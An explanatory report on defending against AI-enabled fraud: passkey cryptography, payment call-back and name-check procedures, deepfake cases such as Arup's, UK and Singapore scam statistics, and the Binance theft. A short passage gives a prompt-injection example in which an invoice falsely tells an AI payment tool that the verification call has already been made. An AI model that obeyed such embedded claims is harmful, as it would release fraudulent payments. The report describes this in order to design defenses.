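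The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Two days earlier, a British official had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

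Outside experts had already been trying to identify the algorithms from government advice. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Its technical notice listed older algorithms for them to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list included P-256 and similar 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, the other common family, and concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

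Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the notice could simply be repeating earlier NSA guidance, which already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems, although experts had rated it weaker than P-256. If the notice were only repeating the old rules, it would have flagged 2,048-bit RSA too.

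On December 3, the day after the NSA's notice, Google gave the stronger reading more support. Its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for websites' identities) that use P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, according to *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026). Chrome will continue to trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which suggests to Garrett that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier has since heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken. The evidence is still indirect, but most of it supports the stronger reading.

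This matters for logins because FIDO2 signs with P-256 or RSA by default, according to *The Qey* (2025). An attacker who could break P-256 would first need the sales manager's public key to forge her signature, and the email provider keeps that key in its database. He might find it easier to attack a certificate authority, because anyone can see its public key. With the authority's private key, he could issue himself a certificate for the provider's real address. If he could also redirect the manager's internet traffic, her phone would find the right address at step 3 and sign, and he could pass the signature on to the provider.

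Browser makers can close the second route without changing anyone's passkey. About a quarter of current web certificates come from authorities that use P-256 (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*), and nearly all of those certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline. Chrome accepts P-256 in a website's own key for now, but breaking that key would let an attacker impersonate only the sites that share its certificate.

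Nobody outside a small group knows what it costs to break a P-256 key. Garrett estimated that extracting a key from a computer's security chip costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars, so a P-256 key in a chip may still be a sound choice if breaking it costs more than that. US agencies judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which Valsorda thought could mean that an attack was barely practical and affordable for only a few organizations. The Corran fraudster would find it far cheaper to call a help desk. A bank that went back to texted passcodes would avoid an expensive and uncertain attack but expose itself to a cheap one that criminals use every day.

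Passkeys still fit the definition of a capability-independent defense, because discovering a weakness in their signature algorithm does not help a better fake website or a more persuasive caller. They do depend on attackers' models in another way, since a model that is good enough at mathematics can undermine the signature. A website can replace a weak algorithm and leave the rest of the login unchanged, whereas the developer of a deepfake detector has to respond to every new generator.

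The replacement for passkey signatures is ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. It relies on different mathematics, though nobody has proved that it can't be broken. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. Valsorda thought the attack was too theoretical to matter in practice, and took it as a sign that the AI companies had examined the new algorithms and found nothing worse.

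Work on the change had begun before the announcement. Mitra (2026) drafted rules for using ML-DSA in web logins. The FIDO Alliance's requirements for websites now recommend the algorithm, according to self-issued, a blog on identity standards. Belfiore (2026) reported in October, in *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques*, that the password manager 1Password supports ML-DSA passkeys. Yubico is testing the algorithm with customers in its *PQC Beta Program*.

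Hardware will take longer because post-quantum signatures are large for a small chip. The smallest ML-DSA signature has 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature. In 2025, *The Qey* listed the size of keys and signatures and the lack of suitable chips among the main obstacles. *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) adds that the certificates and secure channels around passkeys must also change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

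No one can convert an old passkey into a new one, so users will have to register new keys with each website. Criminals can exploit this by sending messages that say a passkey is about to expire, or by calling help desks and claiming the upgrade locked them out. A website can prevent much of this by letting users add the new key only after they have logged in with the old one.

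## Verification procedures in organizations

Secure logins don't stop a deceived clerk from paying a criminal, so whether Corran's clerk pays the fraudster depends on how the firm changes a supplier's details and releases money. The FBI calls such cases business email compromise, a category that also covers fake requests from a company's own executives. The average loss per complaint in 2025 was about $123,000. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026).

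### Five steps before a payment

A finance department that wants protection even from a perfect impostor would take these steps in order:

1. Treat every change of payment details as unverified.
2. Call back on a number already on file.
3. Require two people to approve.
4. Check the account name with the bank.
5. Allow no exception for rank or urgency.

At Corran, the first step means that when an email gives a new bank account for Brandt, the old details stay in the system until someone has confirmed the new ones. The same rule has to cover phone numbers. Otherwise, a fraudster could email a fake new number for Brandt in March, send new bank details in April, and receive the clerk's confirmation call.

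The call is an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a separate channel that the checker already knows and chooses. The clerk should ask Brandt's staff to read out the new account number, because a distracted person may agree if she reads it to them. If Corran's suppliers change their bank details 40 times a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the firm spends only ten hours a year on these calls.

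A second approver helps only if they look at different evidence from the first. Suppose a good fake email requesting a payment fools one employee in five. If two employees judged it independently, it would fool both only one time in 25. But if both read the same email and find the same things convincing, the chance stays close to one in five, and a better-written email raises it. The second approver should therefore look at the record of the call made to confirm the request, including the number dialed and the name of the person who answered. The bank's software can enforce the second approval by requiring a second login to release the payment.

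Confirmation of Payee is Britain's version of the fourth step. The payer enters a name with the account details, and the recipient's bank reports whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. If the clerk enters "Brandt Timber" and the account belongs to a money mule, she sees a warning before she pays. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*), more than 320 organizations offer the check, and it covers over 99 percent of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. Banks run over 2 million checks a day.

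The last step is needed because, if Corran's director can waive the call, a fraudster will pose as the director. The director should announce in advance that nobody will get into trouble for calling to check, even if the call delays a genuine payment.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

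According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026), the criminals assembled the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. Arup said that nobody had broken into its systems, so stronger logins would not have helped. The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the faces and voices on the call dispelled that suspicion.

The first two steps would have stopped the fraud. Under the first, a request to pay unfamiliar accounts would have counted as unverified no matter how many people on screen endorsed it. Under the second, the employee would have called the finance chief on the number in the company directory and learned that the real one knew nothing about the transaction. The employee eventually checked with head office, which exposed the fraud immediately. Checking before the first transfer would have prevented the entire loss.

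The other steps would have been less reliable. A second approver might have joined the same call or accepted a colleague's account of it. The fake meeting already imitated group approval, since several senior people seemed to agree. A name check would have helped only if the employee believed the money was going to a company whose name they already knew. Otherwise, the criminals could have given the account holders' real names and described them as parties to the secret deal. The fifth step matters because the message used rank and secrecy to discourage the employee from asking anyone else.

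Some advisers suggest asking people on a video call to turn their heads or wave a hand in front of their faces, which can disrupt a face swap. This test may have worked in 2024, but unlike a call to a known number, it depends on the quality of the fake.

### Checks that worked

In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received messages and then a phone call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

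The question tested what the caller knew, so a better voice clone would not have helped the impostor. The question was still a weaker check than a call-back. The executive was already suspicious, partly because the messages came from an unfamiliar number, and a less wary colleague might not have asked anything. A criminal who had read Vigna's messages could also have known the answer. A call to Vigna's usual number would have worked in both cases, if a rule had required it.

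Bank staff can also interrupt a payment. A British scheme called the Banking Protocol trains branch employees to recognize signs of fraud and call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. An employee called the police, who arrested two men waiting outside in a van. UK Finance reports that the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million in losses.

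A name check would probably not have helped these customers, since they meant to pay the roofers. The employee could help because she was not part of the deal and could see that the customers were under pressure. But few victims now pay in person. Branch payments accounted for £35.8 million of authorized push payment (APP) losses in 2025, about 6 percent of the total, while mobile app payments accounted for more than half.

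### British losses since 2020

The best statistics on these checks come from Britain, where UK Finance reports the two types of APP fraud separately. The table gives losses in millions of pounds.

| Type of fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate (fake supplier details) | 68.8 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 41.3 |
| CEO fraud | 4.8 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Impersonation of police or bank | 90.9 | 137.3 | 78.9 | 55.5 |
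| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| **All malicious redirection** | **220.3** | **284.2** | **198.1** | **139.3** |
| Purchase scams | 51.1 | 64.1 | 85.9 | 118.1 |
| Investment scams | 109.4 | 171.7 | 107.8 | 221.5 |
| Romance scams | 17.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| Advance fee scams | 22.2 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| **All malicious payee fraud** | **200.5** | **298.8** | **261.5** | **437.2** |

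Malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay a genuine party, fell from 52 percent of losses in 2020 to 24 percent in 2025. In 2025, losses from three of its four types were the lowest since the figures began in 2020. Losses from the fourth, CEO fraud, were the lowest since 2021, but the category is so small that a single theft the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled its 2025 total.

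Malicious payee fraud, in which the party the victim intends to pay is the fraudster, rose 35 percent in 2025, and all four of its types reached record highs.

The name check can explain part of this difference. When a fraudster redirects a payment, the account belongs to someone other than the person the victim means to pay, and the check reveals the mismatch. In an investment scam there is no mismatch. If the victim means to pay "Harbour Growth Partners" and the fraudster has opened an account in that name, the bank reports a match, which may even reassure the victim. Warnings also work badly because the victim trusts the payee. Many of these scams begin with small payments that look normal, and romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments each.

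British businesses' losses to payment redirection fell from £59.5 million in 2020 to £43.7 million in 2025, but their losses to malicious payees rose from £13.8 million to £31.8 million, so their total losses hardly changed. Calling a supplier on the number it provided when it signed up can confirm that the supplier requested a payment, but not that the supplier is legitimate. A firm needs different checks before it first deals with a company, such as speaking to previous customers it found itself or paying only after delivery.

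### Other explanations for the decline

The effect of name checks is hard to measure because Confirmation of Payee began in 2020, according to *Pay.UK discusses the evolution of Confirmation of Payee with Tell.money* (2025), and UK Finance has no comparable fraud figures from before that year. Redirection losses rose 29 percent in 2021, when large banks were already using the check, and fell only afterwards. The pandemic may have hidden an earlier effect, since criminals had many more people at home to call.

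Banks also introduced other defenses. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, banks described better payment monitoring, more targeted warnings and specialist staff who talk to customers before a risky payment. A rule requiring banks to reimburse most victims took effect in October 2024 and gave them another reason to invest. The rule can't explain the earlier £86 million fall in redirection losses between 2021 and 2023. Frontier Economics did not evaluate Confirmation of Payee, so its study can't separate the effect of name checks from that of the other defenses. UK Finance attributes much of the fall in police and bank impersonation to publicity and warnings.

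Late reporting affects malicious payee and redirection fraud differently. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes the claim, which for an investment scam may be long after the payment. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims take up to 18 months on average to report these scams, so some of the 2025 increase reflects payments made earlier. Counted by the date of the scam, APP losses over Faster Payments were about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, though it is too early to tell from that estimate what happened to investment scams. Victims usually discover redirection much sooner, because the real supplier asks for its money. Late reporting may therefore exaggerate the recent rise in malicious payee fraud, but it is unlikely to explain four years of falling redirection losses.

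Some criminals may have switched from redirection to sham investments and shops. Between 2024 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £21 million and malicious payee losses rose by £113 million, so displacement could account for less than a fifth of that rise even if all £21 million had moved. It could account for far more between 2021 and 2025, when redirection losses fell by £145 million and malicious payee losses rose by £138 million. However, these totals don't show whether the same criminals were responsible, and losses from both types fell between 2021 and 2023.

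Criminals have also moved money abroad. *Protection and fraud prevention in payments* explains that Confirmation of Payee covers only domestic payments. APP losses on international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025, and most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought criminals were adjusting their tactics this way. But UK Finance's totals include international payments, so the shift abroad cannot explain the decline.

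Reported American losses from business email compromise rose from about $1.9 billion in 2020 to about $3 billion in 2023 and stayed near that level through 2025. The closest British categories, invoice and CEO fraud, fell by 36 percent from 2020 to 2025. The United States had no nationwide name check in those years, and American law generally lets a bank credit a wire transfer by account number even if the name is wrong.

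This comparison is consistent with the view that name checks matter, but can't prove it. The FBI counts complaints from victims, while UK Finance counts cases confirmed by banks. Recorded American losses could also rise just because more firms report them. Britain differs in other ways too, including its other bank measures.

The British figures are good evidence that better AI doesn't have to mean more redirection fraud. Redirection losses fell by half from their 2021 peak while voice cloning and fluent text became cheap, even though attempts seem to have become more common. The fraud prevention company BioCatch recorded 62 percent more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions, though that figure covers scams of every kind. A combination of name checks, monitoring and warnings probably caused the fall in losses. Nobody has counted how many firms call their suppliers back, so the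 case for calling back rests mainly on how it works and on cases such as Arup's.

### Newsrooms and leaked recordings

Journalists also have to judge whether recordings are genuine. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed how to rig the vote. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law required media and politicians to stay silent about the campaign during those two days, which made it hard to rebut the recording widely.

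Šimečka's party came second, about five points behind Smer. Nobody has shown that the recording decided the election, although some commentators called it the first decided by a deepfake. Many voters already distrusted the media and the voting system. The case is better evidence of how little time a newsroom may have to check a recording.

An editor can apply the finance department's first step and treat every leaked recording as unverified, even if other outlets have already published it. The second step needs changing because the person called may have a reason to lie. When Corran calls Brandt, the supplier has no reason to lie about its own account, but a politician has every reason to deny an embarrassing recording, whether or not it is genuine. A reporter still needs to call the politician but can't rely on the answer alone.

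The reporter needs evidence that neither the leaker nor the speaker controls. She can ask for the original file, the device that recorded it and the names of people who were present. In the Westhaven case, she could ask when the meeting about the hospital took place and check the answer against the mayor's public appearances that day. She could also ask the hospital's other managers whether an agreement exists. If the leaker refuses to provide a date, a place or a second witness, the newsroom has good reason to wait, even if the mayor's voice sounds natural.

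If the newsroom waits, it may hold back a true story until after the vote. The problem is worse when a fake can be perfect, because editors can't tell from the recording whether it is real. They can reduce the harm by reporting the parts they can confirm, such as whether the hospital's contract contains a closing date.

### False denials of genuine recordings

People can also use the existence of deepfakes to escape responsibility for what real recordings show. According to Ferrara, widespread fakes increase the benefit of denial and delay even when an allegation is true. Legal scholars call this the liar's dividend.

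In 2023, recordings appeared in which a voice resembling that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, accused members of his own party of corruption. He said the clips were fabricated. The news site *Rest of World* had independent specialists examine two of them. The specialists couldn't determine whether the first, a noisy clip, was authentic, but concluded that the second was.

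In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling a true scandal misinformation. The politicians gained support when participants had read about the scandal, but the denials had little effect when participants had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic video generators became common, so denials may now work better against video.

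### Election offices and courts

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The state's attorney general announced the next day that the call was fake. Voters could have protected themselves by treating any call about voting rules as unverified and checking their election office's website.

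The offices need the same rule internally. Someone who sounds like Westhaven's chief election official could call a polling station on election day and tell its staff to close early. The staff should hang up and call the number in their printed manual, which reaches the real official. The offices should set up this rule before election day, when a call from the boss is most urgent and hardest to question.

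In many places, election staff phone in early results, and officials later check those figures against signed tally sheets and paper ballots. A fake call might cause confusion for an evening, but it can't change the paper records, so the final count depends less on whether a caller sounds genuine. An office that kept no paper records would have nothing independent to check the calls against.

Courts rely more on recognition. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, someone who offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. A witness who knows the speaker can provide that evidence by identifying the voice. This made sense when voices were hard to imitate, but a relative may sincerely mistake a cloned voice for the real one.

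A proposed addition, Rule 901(c), would handle claims that evidence was fabricated with AI in two stages. The party making the claim would first have to present evidence that could support it. If they did, the other party would have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. The first stage is meant to stop lawyers from challenging every recording without evidence. This requirement may be hard to meet for someone facing a flawless fake, since the file may contain no trace of its origin. That person would need other evidence, such as phone records placing them elsewhere.

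The committee that drafts the rules decided in 2025 to hold 901(c) in reserve because courts had seen few such disputes. It published for comment a different proposal, Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Rule 707 would cover, for example, the output of software that estimates a car's speed from a video, but it would do little about a fake passed off as an ordinary recording.

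When a recording is disputed, a judge can also order the person in it to testify. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued in 2023 that statements by Elon Musk in old interviews might be deepfakes, since he is a frequent target. The judge objected that this would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public, and ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath. Lying under oath carries a penalty, unlike a false denial to a reporter.

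### Checks made through the attacker's channel

Fraudsters most commonly defeat a call-back by supplying the phone number themselves. A fake invoice usually has one on it, and a hurried clerk may call it. Replying to the email is no safer. UK Finance notes that invoice fraudsters often intercept emails or take over an account, so even a message to Brandt's true address may reach the criminal. The PSR advises people who get a call from their bank to hang up and use its public contact details or 159, a British number that connects callers to their own banks. Searching the web for a number is riskier, because criminals can publish false ones.

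Attackers can tamper with the screen on which people approve a payment. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign each large transfer. The hackers had altered the web software the signers used, so the screen showed a routine transfer while the signers authorized something else. At least one signer needed a separate device that displayed what the signature would actually do, because adding more signers who looked at the same page would not have helped.

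### Pressure and insiders

People skip steps when a deadline is close, and fraudsters exploit this by creating deadlines. They also benefit from routine. A manager who approves 200 payments every Friday may stop reading them, so the second approval no longer checks anything. Corran could reduce this risk by asking him to examine only payments to new accounts or with changed details, since a fraudster has to use one of these to redirect money. It could also ask the director to make an occasional urgent request without warning, and thank the clerk who insists on calling to verify it.

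An insider can defeat the steps more directly. An employee who controls the supplier file could replace Brandt's phone number before the fraudster sends his email, and the clerk's call would then reach someone who confirms the fraudulent request. Corran can prevent this by giving control of the file to someone who can't release payments and by keeping a record of every edit. Two dishonest employees working together could still do it.

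Hackers have also offered bribes to staff at the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Kraken and Coinbase, according to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*. Coinbase lost customer data, while the other two blocked the attempts with AI monitoring and strict limits on what each employee could see. These access limits don't depend on recognizing the briber or on how persuasive the offer is.

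### AI tools and the Binance theft

Firms have begun to let AI tools read invoices, update records and propose payments. A tool that decides whether Brandt's email looks genuine judges content, so a perfect impostor gets past it. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a document. An invoice might contain a false statement, meant for the tool, that someone has already made the call. Corran could let the tool prepare a change but not carry it out, and use ordinary software to block the change until an employee records the call. An AI tool could also make the call, as long as nothing in the email could influence which number it dials.

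An AI reviewer can also fail without being attacked. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, reports that the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallets, and that the tools missed a flaw thieves used to steal more than $100 million. The entry doesn't establish that human reviewers would have found the flaw.

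On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance in what Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from the company's own incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
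2. In September, a supposed project director at a nonexistent company contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, including a video call with the "chief executive", the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
3. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
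4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they then took other currencies.

According to the incident report, the AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to others nine days before the theft, and they used stolen credentials to make the transfers. The report doesn't support accounts that say AI approved the payments. The security executive Ori Segal, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the rest.

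Two of the finance department's steps are relevant to this sequence. The second engineer checked his prospective employer through people the attackers had supplied, including the fake chief executive. Looking up the company independently would have been a better check, since it didn't exist. Requiring two approvals would also have given little protection if both approvers had been the developers whose systems the attackers controlled. For a sum of that size, the second approval should come from someone on a different team, using a device that the first person's computer and the company's AI tools can't reach.

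By November 3, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The remaining $3.45 billion was still missing.

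## Payment delays and liability for losses

The thieves who robbed Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes, and ordinary bank transfers now move almost as fast. Britain's Faster Payments system normally delivers up to £1 million within seconds at any hour, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026). A criminal who persuades someone to pay can therefore pass the money on before anyone notices. Banks and the police can slow the money down, and governments can decide who bears the loss when it is not recovered.

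### Tools that slow a payment

Singapore uses all the main tools:

- A cooling-off period makes customers wait after a risky change to an account, such as raising the transfer limit.
- A hold delays a single transfer that looks suspicious.
- A savings lock keeps part of a customer's money out of reach of online banking.
- A police restriction order stops a victim from sending money.
- A freeze stops the receiving account from paying money out.

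Cooling-off periods help most against a criminal who has broken into an account. In Singapore, a newly activated digital token can't approve risky actions for at least 12 hours, so the real customer has time to see the bank's alert and call. The large banks have since added waiting periods for changes to transfer limits and contact details.

Since October 2025 these banks have also blocked or held transfers that would, within 24 hours, take more than half the money out of an account holding at least S$50,000. These limits apply however convincing the impostor is, although he can tell the victim to send smaller amounts over several days. Britain has no such threshold, but since October 2024 its banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

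Singapore's Money Lock lets bank customers choose how much of their savings to lock, and they have to prove their identity in person to unlock it. By June 30, 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked almost S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each, according to the Singapore Police Force. If a retired teacher with S$200,000 locks S$180,000 of it, a criminal who takes over her online banking can steal at most S$20,000. Someone who fully believes a scammer can still unlock the money, but has to make a trip to do so and may have to explain why to a bank employee.

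Restriction orders are for victims who still believe the scammer after the police have spoken to them. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 1, 2025, the police can order banks to stop these victims' transfers for up to 30 days at a time, while leaving them enough money for daily expenses. The order works however persuasive the scammer is, because the victim no longer decides whether the money is sent. It also overrides an adult's choice about their own savings. The police had issued only 18 orders by the end of June 2026.

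Account freezes must be quick to be effective. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, the police froze more than 15,000 bank accounts in 2025 and recovered S$140.5 million, about 15 percent of that year's losses. In the first half of 2026 they recovered S$97.7 million, or 24 percent of losses in that period. "Recovered" here means the police stopped the money before the criminals could move it on, and victims may wait much longer to get it back.

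### Why time helps a persuaded victim

A payment delay helps because other people may learn something in the meantime. A victim who fully believes a scammer may not change her mind after a day, especially if an AI model keeps reassuring her.

Banks often learn about a mule account from another victim. The account may receive money from several people, and once one of them reports it, the bank can protect the rest. The Oregon city office in the FBI's example got its $6 million back this way, after an earlier victim in Missouri had drawn attention to the account.

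Suppose reports about a mule account arrive at random, on average once every *m* days. The chance that at least one arrives during a hold of *T* days is:

1 − e^(−T/m)

With one report every two days, a one-day hold has a 39 percent chance of being long enough and a three-day hold 78 percent. Unless the bank has other ways of recognizing mule accounts, a hold weakens somewhat as scams get better, because other victims may take longer to realize what has happened. If reports come only every four days, the chances fall to 22 and 53 percent.

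In Singapore's Project A.S.T.R.O., the police and banks identify customers who appear to be paying scammers and text them without waiting for them to come forward. In 2025 they sent more than 32,800 messages to over 26,000 people, many of whom had not known they were being deceived. The police estimate that this prevented S$267.5 million in losses, or about S$10,000 per person. That estimate is much less certain than the count of messages, because nobody can observe how much money the victims would otherwise have sent.

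In May and June 2026, Singapore's police and five banks alerted more than 3,300 customers and disrupted over 600 scam attempts, according to the force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026). If each attempt involved a different customer, the alerts stopped a scam for about one recipient in five. The others may have already stopped paying, ignored the message or never been victims.

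Officers also speak directly to people whose banks have noticed suspicious transfers. They intervened with 1,266 such people in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The police estimate that this saved S$72.2 million, about S$57,000 per person. These conversations take far more effort than text messages, but the sums at stake are larger.

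A hold is less useful when nobody has information about the receiving account. If Corran's bank delayed the $84,000 for a day, Brandt would not yet know that its money was missing, because suppliers usually don't complain until an invoice is overdue. The bank would have to use the day to ask the receiving bank how old the account is and who else has paid into it.

### Singapore's measures and results

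Singapore introduced these tools along with many others:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Large banks introduce Money Lock |
| June 2024 | Government issues anti-scam codes for Meta, Telegram, WeChat and Carousell |
| December 2024 | Banks and phone companies become liable for some phishing losses |
| January 2025 | Offences for misusing SIM cards take effect |
| March 2025 | A police team begins tracing stolen cryptocurrency |
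| July 2025 | Police gain the power to restrict victims' accounts |
| October 2025 | Banks hold transfers that drain large accounts; known mules lose some banking services and can't get new phone lines |
| December 2025 | Caning becomes a punishment for scammers and mules |
| February 2026 | Each person may hold at most ten postpaid SIM cards |
| By August 2026 | Large banks add waiting periods for risky account changes |
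| April 2026 | Known mules can't open new cryptocurrency accounts |
| July 2026 | Known mules can't use Singpass, the national login, to register for high-risk services |

Scam cases and losses both fell after 2024:

| Period | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) | Average loss (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | 632.0 | 26,400 |
| 2022 | 31,728 | 660.7 | 20,800 |
| 2023 | 46,563 | 651.8 | 14,000 |
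| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,112.4 | 21,600 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 913.1 | 24,500 |
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 | 25,500 |
| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 | 24,400 |

Cases fell 27.6 percent in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 they were 14.4 percent lower than in the same months a year earlier. Losses fell 17.9 percent in each period, but in 2025 they were still 40 percent higher than in 2023.

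Cases had already fallen 26 percent in the first half of 2025, before the police could restrict victims' accounts and before the banks began holding large transfers. These measures can't have started the decline, though they may have helped continue it. Eighteen restriction orders are also too few to affect a national total.

Online shopping scams, job scams and calls from people posing as friends accounted for 78 percent of the drop in scam cases in 2025. The shopping and fake-friend scams usually take a few thousand dollars or less from each victim, so rules about draining large accounts would rarely apply to them. The police attribute part of the drop to the codes for online platforms, because cases that began on covered platforms fell faster than cases overall.

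The drop in losses in 2025 came entirely from less common types of scam, such as business email compromise and scams that use malicious software, where a few large thefts can change the total. Losses from the ten most common types rose from S$756.9 million to S$825.3 million. Business email compromise losses fell from S$88.5 million to S$35.3 million in 2025, although cases rose slightly. In the first half of 2026, those losses almost tripled from a year earlier, to S$57.3 million. Total losses still fell in that half-year, and the decline was broader, with losses from the ten most common types down 24 percent.

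Later revisions may shrink the 2026 improvement. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) reported losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of 2025, down 12.6 percent from a year earlier. A year later the police revised the figure to S$500.2 million, which reduced the fall to 4.3 percent. If the initial 2026 figure rises by the same proportion, losses will have fallen by about 10 percent instead of 17.9 percent.

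The police wrote only that the 2025 decline "suggests cautiously" that their measures had made scams harder. The Star's *Singapore turns tide in evolving fight against scams* (2026) reports that a police official told the news agency AFP that the police sometimes find themselves "playing catch-up". It also cites an estimate from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that AI-enabled fraud was 4.5 times as profitable as older methods. Singapore's figures can't show how much any one measure contributed, but they show that a country's scam losses can fall while AI makes scams more profitable.

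### Impostor officials, cash and gold

Cases in which criminals posed as government officials more than doubled in 2025, from 1,504 to 3,363, and losses rose from S$151.3 million to S$242.9 million. Usually a caller posing as a bank or insurance employee asks about a suspicious transaction, then transfers the call to a fake police officer, who accuses the victim of money laundering. The fake officer tells the victim to move their savings to a "safety account" or hand them over for investigation.

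Handing over valuables in person avoids every check on bank transfers. Victims withdrew cash, bought gold bars or gathered jewelry and luxury watches, and gave them to a mule. Cheng (2025), in *At least US$5.3 million lost to government official impersonation scams in Singapore*, wrote that the Singapore police received at least 80 reports in June 2025 alone of impostor officials who collected cash or gold. Victims lost at least S$6.7 million, an average of roughly S$84,000 per report. Some also paid money into their credit cards, probably to raise the limit so they could buy more gold.

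The rise in handovers may be displacement, but it was already under way in the first half of 2025, so the holds on large transfers that October can't have caused it. Criminals may have been reacting to account freezes, which were already common. By 2026 the police were also seeing handovers in investment scams.

The switch puts the criminals at more risk, because a model can make the phone call but a person has to collect the gold and can be caught doing so. The police investigated more than 7,000 suspected mules and scammers in 2025 and charged over 940 of them. A victim who needs S$84,000 in cash or gold also has to deal with a bank teller or a dealer, and the police now train both to recognize the signs of a scam.

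Losses to scammers posing as officials fell 32 percent in the first half of 2026, to S$90.8 million. The holds, the caning law, the arrests and the publicity overlapped in those months, so the figures don't show the effect of each one.

### Freezing the accounts of suspected mules

On September 9, 2026, Singapore's parliament unanimously passed a law that extends these powers. The law lets the police order banks and phone companies to share information and disable suspected scam accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). In an earlier trial, each account the police reported to participating banks led them to at least one more scam account that nobody had reported.

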